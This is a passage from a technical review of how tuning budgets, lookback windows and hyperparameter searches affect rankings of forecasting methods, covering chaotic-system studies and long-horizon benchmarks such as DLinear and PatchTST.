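Suppose a team spends a year developing a transformer on the standard electricity benchmark. They try 300 variants and set the default width and dropout to the values that worked best. They then tune the transformer and a baseline with 40 trials each. The published budgets are equal, but the transformer has had 340 trials on that dataset. According to Dahl and colleagues, the tuning effort behind a method is nearly impossible to quantify. They argue that this effort does not matter if the method also works on new problems, because users then benefit from good defaults without extra tuning. Scoring methods on newer data, the remedy for overused public datasets, is therefore a better safeguard than trying to count past trials.

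Software can also tune a model without the user noticing. *Review of automated time series forecasting pipelines* describes automatic versions of exponential smoothing that search over settings and keep the model with the lowest AIC. It also describes analysts applying grid searches to ARIMA models, which extend autoregression with past forecast errors and can work on the changes in a series instead of its values. If an automatic ARIMA allows up to five past values, up to five past errors and either the original series or its changes, a full grid contains 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 models. A benchmark might report this search as one untuned run. A limit on computing time would cover the search but not the year spent on the transformer.

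Expert knowledge is even harder to count in a tuning budget. *TSPP* (Baczek, Zhylko and colleagues, 2023), a forecasting benchmark from NVIDIA, compared neural networks with XGBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees. On road-traffic data recorded every five minutes, the main comparison set the lookback at 12 steps. XGBoost had a mean absolute error of 1.66, slightly worse than the 1.64 of a transformer called TFT. In a follow-up test with varying lookbacks, the automatic search for the neural networks covered 24, 48 and 288 steps, at most one day. A Kaggle Grandmaster (the competition site's top rank) built the XGBoost configuration by hand, with a lookback of 4,043 steps, about two weeks. XGBoost's error fell to 1.58, while TFT's best configuration had 1.63.

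The order of the two models therefore reversed. Two weeks of data include the same hour a week earlier, but none of the lookbacks in the networks' search did, so running the search for longer could not have found this pattern. The result does not show whether boosted trees forecast traffic better than TFT, because the expert changed the inputs as well as the model.

### A week of computing for every model

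*TSPP* set the budget in computing time, giving each model 1,344 GPU-hours on each dataset, or one week on a machine with eight graphics processors. An automatic search chose the model's hyperparameters, training techniques and some of the preprocessing. Baczek and colleagues then retrained the best configuration 64 or 256 times, depending on the dataset, to measure how much its error varied by chance.

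A week allows far more trials for some models than for others. On the traffic data, the best configuration of DeepAR, a recurrent network, took about 22 minutes to train. The best configuration of DCRNN, a recurrent network that also uses a map of how the road sensors connect, took about three hours. If every trial took that long and occupied the whole machine, a week would allow about 464 trials for DeepAR and 55 for DCRNN. DCRNN still had the lower error, 1.54 against 1.73. The unequal number of trials does not undermine this result, because it favoured DeepAR.

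The budget also affects the choice of lookback window. Longer windows usually slow training, and Baczek and colleagues note that the search then tries fewer settings and may miss the best one. TFT's error in the search rose from 1.57 with 24 steps to 1.64 with 288. The longer window may have been worse, or the search may have tried too few settings. For N-BEATS, a feedforward network, the longer window was clearly better, since the error fell from 1.94 to 1.74 over the same range even though the search tried fewer settings.

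Baczek and colleagues conclude that neural networks can rival boosted trees "with minimal effort". The effort was minimal only in the human work on each model, since the networks had up to a week of computing on each dataset. A company with skilled analysts and few graphics processors might reasonably consider the boosted trees cheaper.

### One budget for all the families

Another approach is to treat the model family as one more hyperparameter. The search first picks a family, then settings for it, and all the families share one budget. In *TRACE-CASH*, Huang, Wu and Tseng (2026) compared seven such search methods on 41 forecasting tasks. Each search had 200 trials to divide among nine neural forecasters, from a linear model to transformers. Failed trials counted toward the 200, so a model that often crashed used up trials without producing a forecast.

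If a search divided the 200 trials evenly, each family would get about 22, enough for a 68 percent chance of trying at least one setting in the top 5 percent. Most search methods instead give more trials to families that have done well so far. This makes sense for someone who needs one good forecast, but it is a poor way to rank the families, because one that needs careful tuning may do badly in its first few trials and never get many more. Huang and colleagues therefore rank the search methods, not the families. A shared budget of trials also ignores running time, since an hour-long transformer run and a one-minute linear run each count as one trial.

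The ranking of the search methods also depended on the budget. Over the first 75 trials, a method that used a language model to suggest settings had the best average rank, 3.50, against 3.75 for TRACE-CASH. Over the remaining 125, TRACE-CASH was best with 3.16. Random search's average rank worsened from 4.15 to 4.81, probably because it does not learn from earlier trials.

### Does a stated purpose settle the matter?

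One reply is that a comparison needs only a stated purpose, not perfect equality. If the grid operator has one machine and a free weekend, computing time is the right unit, and the linear model's 2,400 trials are a real advantage of a fast method rather than a bias. A retailer who will never tune anything should compare defaults. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) takes this approach and looks for optimizers that suit someone with no prior knowledge of good values for the problem. Choi and colleagues had in mind a careful practitioner who tunes everything.

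Dahl and colleagues' AlgoPerf benchmark has two sets of rules, which serve different purposes. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) describes the first, under which entrants supply their own search space and the organisers draw five trials per task from it. Under the second, entrants must tune automatically or submit one setting for all tasks. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues show how much the purpose matters by running 100 random settings of each of four optimizers on nine tasks. The scores below compare the time allowed with the time needed to reach a target accuracy (partly by projection), so higher is better. A setting failed if its average score was 0.2 or less.

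| Optimizer | Hyperparameters | Best single setting for all tasks | Best setting for each task | Settings that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 3 | 0.989 | 1.509 | 70% |
| Muon | 5 | 0.927 | 1.973 | 71% |
| DiLoCo | 4 | 0.786 | 1.279 | 1% |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 0.583 | 1.403 | 85% |

NAdamW is best for a user who wants one setting for all tasks, and Muon is best for a user who can tune each task thoroughly. With five random trials or fewer, DiLoCo has the highest expected score, because almost none of its settings fail. With AdEMAMix, five random settings have a 44 percent chance of all failing. The number of hyperparameters explains only part of the difference in failure rates, since NAdamW has the fewest and still failed 70 times as often as DiLoCo. The failure rates also depend on the hyperparameter ranges that Kasimbeg and colleagues chose.

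A purpose therefore determines the unit and size of the budget, but it also has to specify the user's knowledge and goal. "A weekend on one machine" does not determine whether the search space includes a lookback of 168 hours. An operator who knows that demand follows a weekly cycle would include it, and a newcomer might not. The goal affects which training run to use. When Dahl and colleagues trained the same network with AdamW, the typical error was 22.7 percent with 186,666 steps and 22.6 percent with 233,333. A researcher aiming for the lowest error would report the longer run, but using it as a benchmark for speed would make AdamW look 25 percent slower than necessary. Researchers also need to fix the purpose before they see the results, because with the scores above, supporters of three of the four optimizers could each find a purpose for which theirs is best.

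Dahl and colleagues point out that a result about one tuned version of a method is not a result about the method in general, whatever the purpose of the comparison. In an example from Kasimbeg and colleagues, an entry under the name AdEMAMix came second of 13 with a score of 0.519. Its distinctive feature was set to switch on gradually over 500,000 steps, far longer than any of the training runs, so in practice the entry was a well-tuned AdamW. An entry that did use the feature scored 0.246 and came twelfth.

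Sometimes, though, a researcher can show that the choice of budget does not matter. *TabPack* (2026) compares models for tabular data under a range of time budgets. In the grid operator's case, equal trials and equal computing time both give the transformer 40 trials, so only the linear model's budget differs. The operator can score the linear model after 40 trials and again after 2,400; the extra trials take 39 hours and 20 minutes. If the transformer beats both versions, or loses to both, the two rules agree on which model is better. The operator has to choose between the rules only if the transformer's error lies between the linear model's two errors.

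## Is tuning only the lookback window a fair test? The case of chaotic systems

Almost every forecasting method uses some stretch of past data, so a researcher can try to treat methods equally by tuning only the lookback window for each one and leaving everything else at its default. Two studies of the same chaotic systems reached opposite conclusions, and tuning is one possible reason. *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (Gilpin, 2023) tuned only the nearest equivalent of the lookback window and found that large neural networks forecast best. *Machine Learning for Predicting Chaotic Systems* (Schötz, White and colleagues, 2024) tuned up to four hyperparameters per method and found that simple, fast methods were far more accurate than neural networks.

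A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but small errors in a forecast of it grow exponentially. The best-known example is the Lorenz system, a highly simplified model of convection in the air. Its state consists of three numbers, which change at the rates

$$\dot x=\sigma(y-x),\qquad \dot y=x(\rho-z)-y,\qquad \dot z=xy-\beta z$$

where $\sigma$, $\rho$ and $\beta$ are constants. The exact state at one moment determines the entire future. An error in that state grows by a factor of about 2.7 in each Lyapunov time, a timescale that differs from system to system. After ten Lyapunov times, an error of one part in a million has become an error of about 2 percent.

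Researchers can simulate such systems without noise, and the rules never change, so the data avoid two of the main difficulties of real series. *Chaos as an interpretable benchmark for forecasting and data-driven modelling* (Gilpin, 2021) introduced a database of 131 chaotic systems. Other researchers have since extended it, and both studies used later versions.

### One hyperparameter for 24 methods

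Gilpin compared 24 methods, from a constant forecast to transformers, on 135 chaotic systems sampled at 100 time points per dominant cycle. For each method and system, a grid search trained every candidate on 1,000 points (about 11 Lyapunov times on average) and scored its forecast of the next 200. Gilpin then fitted the selected version to a trajectory of the same system from a different starting state and scored its forecasts up to 50 cycles ahead.

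The paper calls this search time-series cross-validation, but the procedure it describes splits the data into training and validation sets only once, so each setting's score comes from a single forecast origin.

Each method's tuned hyperparameter was the one closest to a lookback window:

| Methods | Tuned hyperparameter | Range |
|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS, N-HiTS, transformer, recurrent and convolutional networks | Input length | 2 to 50 points |
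| Linear regression and two variants | Input length | 2 to 50 points |
| Random forest, XGBoost | Number of past values used as features | 2 to 50 points |
| Automatic ARIMA | Number of lags | 2 to 50 points |
| Neural ordinary differential equation (a network that learns rates of change) | Number of earlier points supplied | 2 to 120 points |
| Echo state network (a reservoir computer), nonlinear vector autoregression | Leakage rate | 0.01 to 1.2 |

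Nonlinear vector autoregression, or nVAR, is a regression on past values and their products. Some researchers call it a next-generation reservoir computer, although it has no reservoir.

Gilpin gives two reasons for the rule. The first is that different methods have different hyperparameters, so tuning one they share gives them comparable amounts of model selection. The second is that the lookback window can determine the result of a comparison. Given only a single point as input, a transformer or recurrent network cannot use past context, and Gilpin suggests that this may explain why neural networks did poorly against reservoir computers in some earlier studies.

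N-BEATS had the lowest error, and N-HiTS, the transformer and a recurrent network called LSTM were also among the best. The best forecasts stayed usable for about 14 Lyapunov times on average, meaning that their symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) stayed below 50. That limit is lenient, since a forecast that is always 40 percent too low scores exactly 50. Reservoir computers were competitive and took about a hundredth of the training time. As Gilpin increased the amount of training data, nVAR improved quickly at first, but the large networks later overtook it.

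Gilpin declined to endorse particular methods because the ranking applies only to the hyperparameters and ranges searched. The paper concludes only that some methods produce strong results "with minimal fine-tuning". The experiment supports this, since it compared methods using their published defaults and a suitable lookback window. It shows much less about how accurate each method could become with further tuning.

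### More tuning for cheaper methods

Schötz and colleagues adjusted the search to the cost of the method. They tuned several hyperparameters of fast methods and gave slow ones a short list of settings. For the fast methods they used a local grid search:

1. Choose a few starting values for each hyperparameter, and try every combination.
2. Take the best combination so far.
3. Move each numerical hyperparameter one step down and one step up from there, and try all the new combinations.
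4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are no new combinations to try.

For example, the penalty on large weights started at $10^{-12}$, $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-4}$, and each step changed it by a factor of ten. If $10^{-8}$ did best, the search tried $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$. If neither was better, it stopped there. This kept the number of trials small, but the search could miss a better value, such as $10^{-6}$.

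The echo state network had four tuned hyperparameters and 72 starting combinations, and its search tried an average of 288.5 settings per system on the noise-free data. The transformer had five settings, and each type of recurrent network had three. But the transformer's five settings took about an hour per system, while the echo state network's search took about four minutes. This rule therefore gives fast methods more trials and slow methods more computing time. Schötz and colleagues concede that perfect fairness seems unachievable, because the choice of hyperparameters, starting values and step sizes also affects the result.

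They selected settings by a new measure, the cumulative maximum error (CME). Let $e_k$ be the distance between the forecast and the true state at step $k$, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the true states over the forecast period. With $m$ steps,

$$\text{CME}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{k\le j}\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{e_k}{s}\right)$$

The CME formula caps each error at one standard deviation, replaces it with the largest capped error so far, and averages the results. Suppose the errors at five steps are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 1.5 and 0.4 standard deviations. The running maximum is 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 1 and 1, so the CME is 0.54. The last error counts as 1 instead of 0.4 because, in a chaotic system, a forecast that has diverged from the true values and later comes close to them has probably done so by chance.

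A perfect forecast has a CME of 0, and one that is perfect for the first half of the test and useless afterwards has a CME of 0.5. Shifting or rescaling the data does not change CME, but shifting does change sMAPE. If the true value is 1 and the forecast is 2, sMAPE is 67, and adding 100 to both reduces it to 1. But CME depends on the length of the test, so values from tests of different lengths are not comparable.

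Schötz and colleagues used 133 of the systems, again with 1,000 points for training and 200 to forecast, and with separate trajectories for tuning and testing. They also computed the CME of Gilpin's published forecasts. These are some of the medians over all systems on noise-free data:

| Method | Who ran it | What the search varied | Median CME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spline and polynomial | Schötz and colleagues | Degree, penalty | 0.0041 |
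| nVAR | Schötz and colleagues | Degree, penalty, number and spacing of past states | 0.0054 |
| Spline and polynomial, degree 4 | Schötz and colleagues | Nothing | 0.0079 |
| Echo state network | Schötz and colleagues | Input scaling, penalty, step length, seed | 0.030 |
| One-step polynomial, degree 4 | Schötz and colleagues | Nothing | 0.040 |
| GRU (a recurrent network) | Schötz and colleagues | Three layouts | 0.40 |
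| N-BEATS | Gilpin | Lookback | 0.56 |
| Analog | Schötz and colleagues | Exclusion margin | 0.60 |
| Transformer | Schötz and colleagues | Five combinations | 0.63 |
| Echo state network | Gilpin | Leakage rate | 0.79 |
| nVAR | Gilpin | Leakage rate | 0.80 |
| Transformer | Gilpin | Lookback | 0.81 |

The one-step polynomial uses the current state to predict the change to the next one. The spline method draws a smooth curve through the data, fits a polynomial to the curve's rate of change, and solves the resulting equations forward in time. The analog method involves no training. It finds the past state most similar to the current one and uses what followed as its forecast. N-BEATS was the only one of Gilpin's methods that beat the analog method.

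### Did the extra tuning cause the change?

Between the two studies, the median error of nVAR fell by a factor of about 150 and that of the echo state network by a factor of 26. Schötz and colleagues conclude that tuning the key hyperparameters is critical for these methods. But the two versions of each method differ in more than the search. For the echo state network, the two studies did not tune a single hyperparameter in common:

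| Hyperparameter | Gilpin | Schötz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir size | 500 | 400 |
| Strength of internal connections (spectral radius) | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Leakage rate | Tuned, 0.01 to 1.2 | Not tuned |
| Input scaling | 1.0 | Tuned, $10^{-7}$ to 100 |
| Readout penalty | $10^{-4}$ | Tuned, $10^{-15}$ to 100 |
| Random seed | Not tuned | Best of four |

The readout penalty may explain much of the difference. When the data has no noise to suppress, a large penalty mainly makes the fit less exact, and chaos magnifies the inaccuracy. Suppose a model makes a small error $\delta$ at every step, and each error grows by a factor of 2.7 every 91 steps, roughly the average Lyapunov time in this database. If the errors all add up, the total after 200 steps is about $730\,\delta$. A one-step error of 0.001 standard deviations would ruin the end of the forecast, while one of 0.00001 would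 hardly matter. A hyperparameter with a negligible effect on next-step accuracy can therefore decide the ranking.

Gilpin also chose settings by a different measure, sMAPE, while Schötz and colleagues used CME, the measure in the table. This favoured Schötz and colleagues' methods, but probably not by much, because the two measures usually ranked methods similarly.

The untuned methods provide a cleaner test, because Schötz and colleagues ran tuned and untuned versions of the same method with the same code. Tuning the spline method reduced its median CME to 0.0041, from 0.0079 for an untuned version with a polynomial of degree 4 and from 0.21 for one with degree 2. Tuning therefore reduced the error about 2-fold or 50-fold, depending on the default degree.

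An untuned method can also be accurate because its default happens to suit the test systems. PySINDy's *Large-scale benchmarking for system identification methods*, a guide to a program that infers equations from data, lists 70 systems in the database whose equations are polynomials of degree 4 or less. A default of degree 4 can represent all of them exactly, but a default of degree 2 cannot represent those of degree 3 or 4. The best default also depends on the amount of data. On the standard Lorenz system with 1,000 training points, the one-step polynomial had a CME of 0.038 with degree 4 and 0.15 with degree 6. With 10,000 points, degree 6 was almost perfect, at 0.000009, while degree 4 improved only to 0.026.

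The match between polynomials and these systems explains at most part of the gap between the studies. Gilpin's nVAR also used quadratic terms, but its median CME was still 0.80. The echo state network has no polynomial terms, yet it improved 26-fold. Hyperparameters, implementation, or both must have made the difference for these two methods, but the studies do not separate the two causes.

They also leave open how much tuning would have improved N-BEATS, because Schötz and colleagues used Gilpin's forecasts and did not retune it. N-BEATS would have needed a 19-fold reduction in error to match their echo state network. The other neural networks improved much less than that between the studies. The transformer's error fell from 0.81 to 0.63 and the plain recurrent network's from 0.76 to 0.62, although these had only five and three settings. Schötz and colleagues also tried wider and deeper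 versions of the neural differential equation on the Lorenz system and found no significant improvement. Simple methods would probably still lead on noise-free data if the networks had more tuning, but neither study tested this.

Part of the gain from a longer search did not carry over to new data. The echo state network's median CME rose from 0.0040 on the validation data to 0.030 on the test data, while that of the untuned one-step polynomial of degree 4 rose from 0.033 to 0.040. Schötz and colleagues attribute the network's larger increase to overfitting, since the search compared hundreds of settings on one validation trajectory per system. The tuned network still had a slightly lower test error than the polynomial.

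### Is a leakage rate a lookback window?

The leakage rate of an echo state network controls how quickly the reservoir replaces its old state with new information. In the usual form of the equation, the reservoir state $\mathbf r_t$ changes according to

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}=(1-a)\,\mathbf r_t+a\tanh\!\left(W\mathbf r_t+W_{\text{in}}\mathbf x_t\right)$$

where $a$ is the leakage rate, $\mathbf x_t$ the input, and $W$ and $W_{\text{in}}$ random matrices. The share of an old state that survives directly for $k$ steps is $(1-a)^k$. With $a=0.01$ this is 37 percent after 100 steps, and with $a=0.5$ it is 0.1 percent after ten. A low leakage rate therefore gives the reservoir a longer memory, much as a long lookback does for other methods.

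However, the leakage rate matches a lookback window only loosely. A lookback of 50 supplies the last 50 values intact and nothing older, while a reservoir blends all earlier inputs into one state. The term $W\mathbf r_t$ in the equation above also passes on the old state, even at a leakage rate of 1, which Gilpin compares to having no memory. How fast that memory fades depends on the spectral radius of $W$. For small signals, about 90 percent of it remains after ten steps with a radius of 0.99, and one part in ten billion with a radius of 0.1. A search over the leakage rate alone therefore adjusts only part of the network's memory. At the top of Gilpin's range, a rate of 1.2 makes the factor $1-a$ negative, which has no counterpart in a lookback window.

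For nVAR, the number and spacing of past states are much closer equivalents of the lookback window. Schötz and colleagues tuned both, whereas Gilpin fixed the delay at 100 points and lists a leakage rate as the tuned hyperparameter.

### Does a noise-free system need a lookback window?

In both studies the models received every variable of the system. Without noise, the current state then determines the future, so earlier states add nothing in principle. Schötz and colleagues make this point about Gilpin's choice of hyperparameter, and their results support it. Random features, a method that resembles an echo state network without memory, had a median CME of 0.029, against 0.030 for the echo state network. However, the echo state network also had little memory, because its spectral radius was 0.1. On the standard Lorenz system, a one-step polynomial of degree 6 that used only the current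 state was about as accurate as solving the true equations from a starting state known to nine digits.

Past states can still help a particular model. Two successive states show how fast the system is moving and in which direction, which may be hard for a simple model to calculate from one state. Gilpin notes that nVAR can combine past states in the same way as standard numerical methods for solving differential equations. The past states make the calculation easier but add no information, and other hyperparameters can matter more. Tuning only the lookback window formally treated the methods equally, but it probably put reservoir computers at a disadvantage because it left their readout penalty and input scaling untuned.

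The lookback matters more when some of the variables are hidden. It takes two successive positions of a pendulum to show which way it is swinging. Similarly, several past values of $x$ in the Lorenz system can stand in for the unseen $y$ and $z$. Grid operators usually have hidden variables too, because past demand reflects the weather, the day of the week and other influences that the series does not record.

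### How noise changes the ranking

Schötz and colleagues repeated the comparison on a noisy version of the database, in which small random shocks disturb the system as it evolves. Errors rose steeply, and the neural networks moved up:

| Method | Rank without noise | Rank with noise | Median CME with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 16 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Transformer | 28 | 4 | 0.77 |
| Plain recurrent network | 27 | 5 | 0.77 |
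| nVAR | 2 | 6 | 0.77 |
| Spline and polynomial, tuned | 1 | 9 | 0.78 |
| Analog | 23 | 17 | 0.81 |
| Spline and polynomial, degree 4 | 4 | 21 | 0.85 |

These ranks cover the 33 methods that Schötz and colleagues ran on both versions. An echo state network ranked first on the noisy data, at 0.73, so a well-tuned method that needs little compute still led. N-BEATS is missing because no published forecasts existed for the noisy data.

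The large changes in rank reflect small differences in error. The medians of the top 17 methods lie between 0.73 and 0.81, and each is computed from one test trajectory per system. The results do show that the very large advantage of polynomial methods depends on clean data. With noise, a flexible polynomial partly fits the shocks, and the untuned spline method did better with degree 2 than with degree 4.

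Noise also made validation scores less reliable. The winning echo state network had a median CME of 0.36 on the validation data and 0.73 on the test data, while the untuned one-step polynomial of degree 4 had a median of 0.84 on both. This again suggests that the longer search overfit.

In a second set of experiments, Schötz and colleagues reduced the role of chance by simulating three versions of the Lorenz system, with 10 trajectories for tuning and 100 for testing for each version. The rankings were mostly stable, although some methods two or three places apart swapped positions. With only 10 test trajectories, most methods would have been statistically indistinguishable.

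The noise in these experiments affected only the measurements, not the system itself. The neural networks still did poorly, with the GRU, the transformer and the plain recurrent network all ranking between 26th and 31st of 33. Memory became useful because a single noisy reading no longer reveals the exact state, and the echo state networks tended to beat random features, which have no memory. When the observations were noise-free but taken at random intervals, a method based on Gaussian processes, which fit smooth curves and estimate their uncertainty, rose from the middle of the ranking to first place on all three systems.

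### Pretrained forecasters on the same systems

Zhang and Gilpin (2024), in *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, applied the lookback rule in a comparison with Chronos, a family of pretrained forecasters. As far as they know, Chronos's training data contained no chaotic systems. They simulated 20 trajectories of each of the 135 systems, with 30 points per Lyapunov time. Chronos received 512 points as context and forecast the next 300. The other models trained on the same 512 points.

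For these other models, Zhang and Gilpin tuned only the lookback. They trained each candidate on the first 435 points, scored it on the remaining 77, and chose by the average score over the 20 trajectories. They still used a single split, but averaging over 20 trajectories made the choice depend much less on luck than a search on one trajectory. Like the earlier study, they tuned only the lookback mainly because all the models share this hyperparameter, and they add that it resembles the context length of Chronos.

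The three largest versions of Chronos forecast accurately for longer than every trained model except N-BEATS. The trained models included nVAR, an LSTM and a small transformer. The best forecasts remained accurate for about one Lyapunov time, compared with 14 in the earlier study. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the models now received only one variable at a time, the data were coarser, and the limit on sMAPE was 30 instead of 50.

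Because the other variables were hidden, tuning the lookback made more sense than in the 2023 study. But the nVAR results still apply only to a version with its other settings fixed, and the gap between the two earlier versions of nVAR is a reason for caution. Zhang and Gilpin point out that nVAR and recurrent networks can forecast further ahead with more data.

Chronos often forecast by finding a stretch of its context that resembled the latest points and continuing in the same way, which Zhang and Gilpin call context parroting. The analog method works similarly. It beat all but one of the models in the 2023 study, so it would be a natural baseline here, but Zhang and Gilpin do not include it among the trained models and baselines they describe.

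Chronos improved as its context grew to the full 512 points, or 17 Lyapunov times, although values in these systems stay correlated for only about one Lyapunov time. Distant points can still help because they contain more stretches to copy and show which states the system tends to visit. Long contexts helped even when Zhang and Gilpin cut them into short pieces and shuffled them, which suggests that information about commonly visited states is useful too.

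Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025), in *Panda*, later trained a transformer on about 20,000 simulated chaotic systems that an evolutionary algorithm had generated. It could forecast systems outside its training data without further training, and also worked on some experimental recordings. Panda's users do not have to tune a lookback or a penalty for each new system. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tested Panda on a simulated food chain in which a population can die out. Panda predicted several cycles accurately, but its longer forecasts could drift towards a constant value even when the populations kept fluctuating, so it could not reliably predict a collapse.

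## How much do long-horizon rankings depend on the lookback window and tuning?

Most work on long-horizon forecasting relies on the same few recorded datasets, usually Electricity (hourly consumption of 321 customers), Traffic (hourly road occupancy at 862 sensors), Weather (21 measurements every ten minutes in Germany) and four sets of readings from electricity transformers (ETTh1, ETTh2, ETTm1 and ETTm2). Models forecast the next 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps on each of these seven datasets, which makes 28 tasks. On most of these tasks, the choice of lookback alone can determine whether a well-known linear model beats a well-known transformer.

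### Linear models at 336 steps, transformers at 96

Zeng, Chen and colleagues started the dispute with *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022), which compared transformers designed for long horizons with a plain linear model and two variants, DLinear and NLinear. DLinear splits the input into a moving average and a remainder and applies a separate linear map to each. NLinear subtracts the last input value before the linear map and adds it back afterwards. On all 28 tasks, the best linear model's MSE was 0.8 to 30 percent lower than the best transformer's.

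The linear models used a lookback of 336 steps and the transformers used 96. Zeng and colleagues explain that they chose a length to suit each kind, because linear models underfit with short inputs and transformers tend to overfit with long ones. They also tried lookbacks from 24 to 720 steps. On most datasets, the linear models' errors fell as the window grew, while the transformers' errors mostly fluctuated or rose.

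Their other results make it possible to check how much of the linear models' lead came from the longer window. These are the errors on ETTh1, where the strongest transformer was FEDformer:

| Horizon | Plain linear, lookback 96 | Plain linear, lookback 336 | NLinear, lookback 336 | FEDformer, lookback 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.374 | 0.376 |
| 192 | 0.438 | 0.418 | 0.408 | 0.420 |
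| 336 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.429 | 0.459 |
| 720 | 0.515 | 0.624 | 0.440 | 0.506 |

With equal lookbacks of 96, the plain linear model lost to FEDformer at every horizon. The longer window put it slightly ahead at the two shorter horizons but made it much worse at 720 steps. The linear models won at the longer horizons only with extra preprocessing, such as NLinear's subtraction. On daily exchange rates, however, the plain linear model beat FEDformer at all four horizons even when both had 96 steps. The longer lookback therefore explains the result on some datasets but not others.

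### What happened when PatchTST got the longer window

*A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (Nie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) introduced PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts each series separately with shared weights. PatchTST's default lookback is 336, the same as DLinear's, and a second version uses 512. Nie and colleagues worried that a fixed lookback of 96 might underestimate the older transformers, so they re-ran FEDformer and two others at six lookbacks from 24 to 720 and kept the best result for each task.

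Neither the paper nor the instructions in its code repository, *PatchTST*, say whether the best result was chosen by validation error or test error. The paper describes picking the best of "those six results", which suggests test error. If so, the choice made the older transformers look better than they were, so it cannot have created PatchTST's lead over them.

The re-run changed little. FEDformer's error was about 5 percent lower on average over the 28 tasks than in the figures Zeng and colleagues used, and DLinear still beat it on 25 tasks, down from 27. On Weather at the shortest horizon, the best of the six new runs was worse than the old figure (0.238 against 0.217), so a re-run does not always reproduce a model's published accuracy.

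PatchTST depended on the lookback far more. Nie and colleagues also report its error at each of the six lookbacks, which allows a comparison with DLinear's published results on the 28 tasks:

| Lookbacks | PatchTST better | DLinear better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST 96, DLinear 336 | 3 | 25 | 0 |
| Both 336 | 26 | 1 | 1 |

If Nie and colleagues had followed the custom of giving transformers 96 input steps and linear models 336, PatchTST would have looked like another transformer that could not beat a linear model. The older transformer designs tended to overfit long inputs, but this is not true of all transformers.

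### One lookback for everyone, or each model's own?

Many later papers gave every model 96 steps anyway. *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues, 2025) criticises this practice as arbitrary. A common lookback of 96 gives all the models the same information, requires little compute for training, and lets researchers compare their results with earlier tables. But 96 steps cover four days of hourly data, one day of the 15-minute ETTm readings and only 16 hours of the Weather data, which is less than a full daily cycle.

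Papers that let the lookback vary often do so unevenly. *PDETime* (2024) used 336 steps for DLinear, 512 for PatchTST and 96 for its other baselines. Abdelmalak and colleagues point to a more extreme case, in which IRPA's developers tried lookbacks of up to 3,600 steps for their own method but gave every baseline 96.

Keeping a baseline's published lookback is defensible, since its developers presumably chose a value that worked, but they may have chosen it for convenience or to match an older paper. A poorly chosen lookback can handicap a baseline by as much as the improvements that new papers report. For instance, *Multi-Order Wavelet Derivative Transform for Deep Time Series Forecasting* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the MSE of its model, WaveTS, is 5.1 percent lower than that of earlier models. Lengthening PatchTST's lookback from 192 to 336 alone reduces its error on Electricity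 at the shortest horizon by 6 percent.

Another approach is to try the same list of lookbacks for every model and keep the best for each. *LETS Forecast* did this with 96, 192, 336 and 512 steps, and called it a fair comparison. It also notes that the list can disadvantage its own type of model, which needs long inputs, because some tasks required forecasts of 720 steps from at most 512. *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need* instead matched the list to each dataset's cycles. For hourly data it used 168, 336, 672 and 1,344 steps, all of which are whole weeks. Of the lookbacks in *LETS Forecast*, only 336 is a whole number of weeks on hourly data.

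A longer common lookback would not solve the problem, because models differ in how much they gain from extra input. *RI-Loss* (2025) found that DLinear and iTransformer, a transformer that models relations between series, gained more from longer windows than two older transformers did. A short common lookback makes sense for someone with little history, but someone with years of data has no reason to limit a model to 96 steps if it does better with 336.

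### Tuning the lookback together with everything else

Abdelmalak and colleagues tuned the lookback along with other hyperparameters. They compared DLinear and PatchTST with two feedforward networks, TSMixer and TimeMixer, and two transformers, iTransformer and Crossformer. For each combination of model, dataset and horizon, they ran 20 trials using a search that learns from earlier results. The lookback could be 96, 192, 336, 512 or 720, and they selected the configuration with the lowest validation MSE. They averaged the test results over five seeds and included the last, incomplete batch in the score.

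The study's most direct evidence on lookback comes from Weather at a horizon of 96 steps, where the other hyperparameters were retuned for each lookback. Crossformer was well ahead of TimeMixer with 96 steps of input but behind it with 336. Because of the retuning, the reversal is not just a result of one model's defaults suiting one length. But this is a single task, and the study's main tables contain only tuned results, so they do not show how often a fixed lookback would have changed the ranking.

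After tuning, PatchTST had the best average rank on the seven datasets, 2.14 among ten model versions, followed by TSMixer with 2.71. Abdelmalak and colleagues conclude that PatchTST remains the state of the art, but its first places, on three datasets, are less secure than that suggests. On ETTh1 it beat DLinear with 0.422 against 0.423. On Electricity and Traffic, some models ran out of memory, so they copied those models' results from the paper that introduced TimeMixer. The copied results also came from tuning the lookback and other hyperparameters, but in a separate search, so part of the comparison on these two datasets is between models tuned in different searches.

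Twenty trials may also have been too few. Besides the lookback, the common search space covered the learning rate (from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-2}$), two settings for the network's width, one to ten layers and dropout from 0 to 0.9. If the search spread its trials evenly, it tried each lookback about four times. Comparing the results with earlier papers supports this worry:

| Average MSE over four horizons | Published, fixed lookback of 336 | After 20 trials |
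|---|---|---|
| DLinear, Weather | 0.246 | 0.289 |
| DLinear, ETTh2 | 0.431 | 0.507 |
| PatchTST, Weather | 0.230 | 0.245 |
| PatchTST, ETTh2 | 0.331 | 0.365 |

The tuned models did worse than the untuned ones by 7 to 18 percent. Differences in evaluation code may explain a little of this gap. With its published error, PatchTST would have come first on ETTh2 and tied for first on Weather. Abdelmalak and colleagues suggest that PatchTST did relatively badly on Weather because the series there are more closely related, but an unsuccessful hyperparameter search would explain the result equally well.

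### Separate or joint treatment of the series

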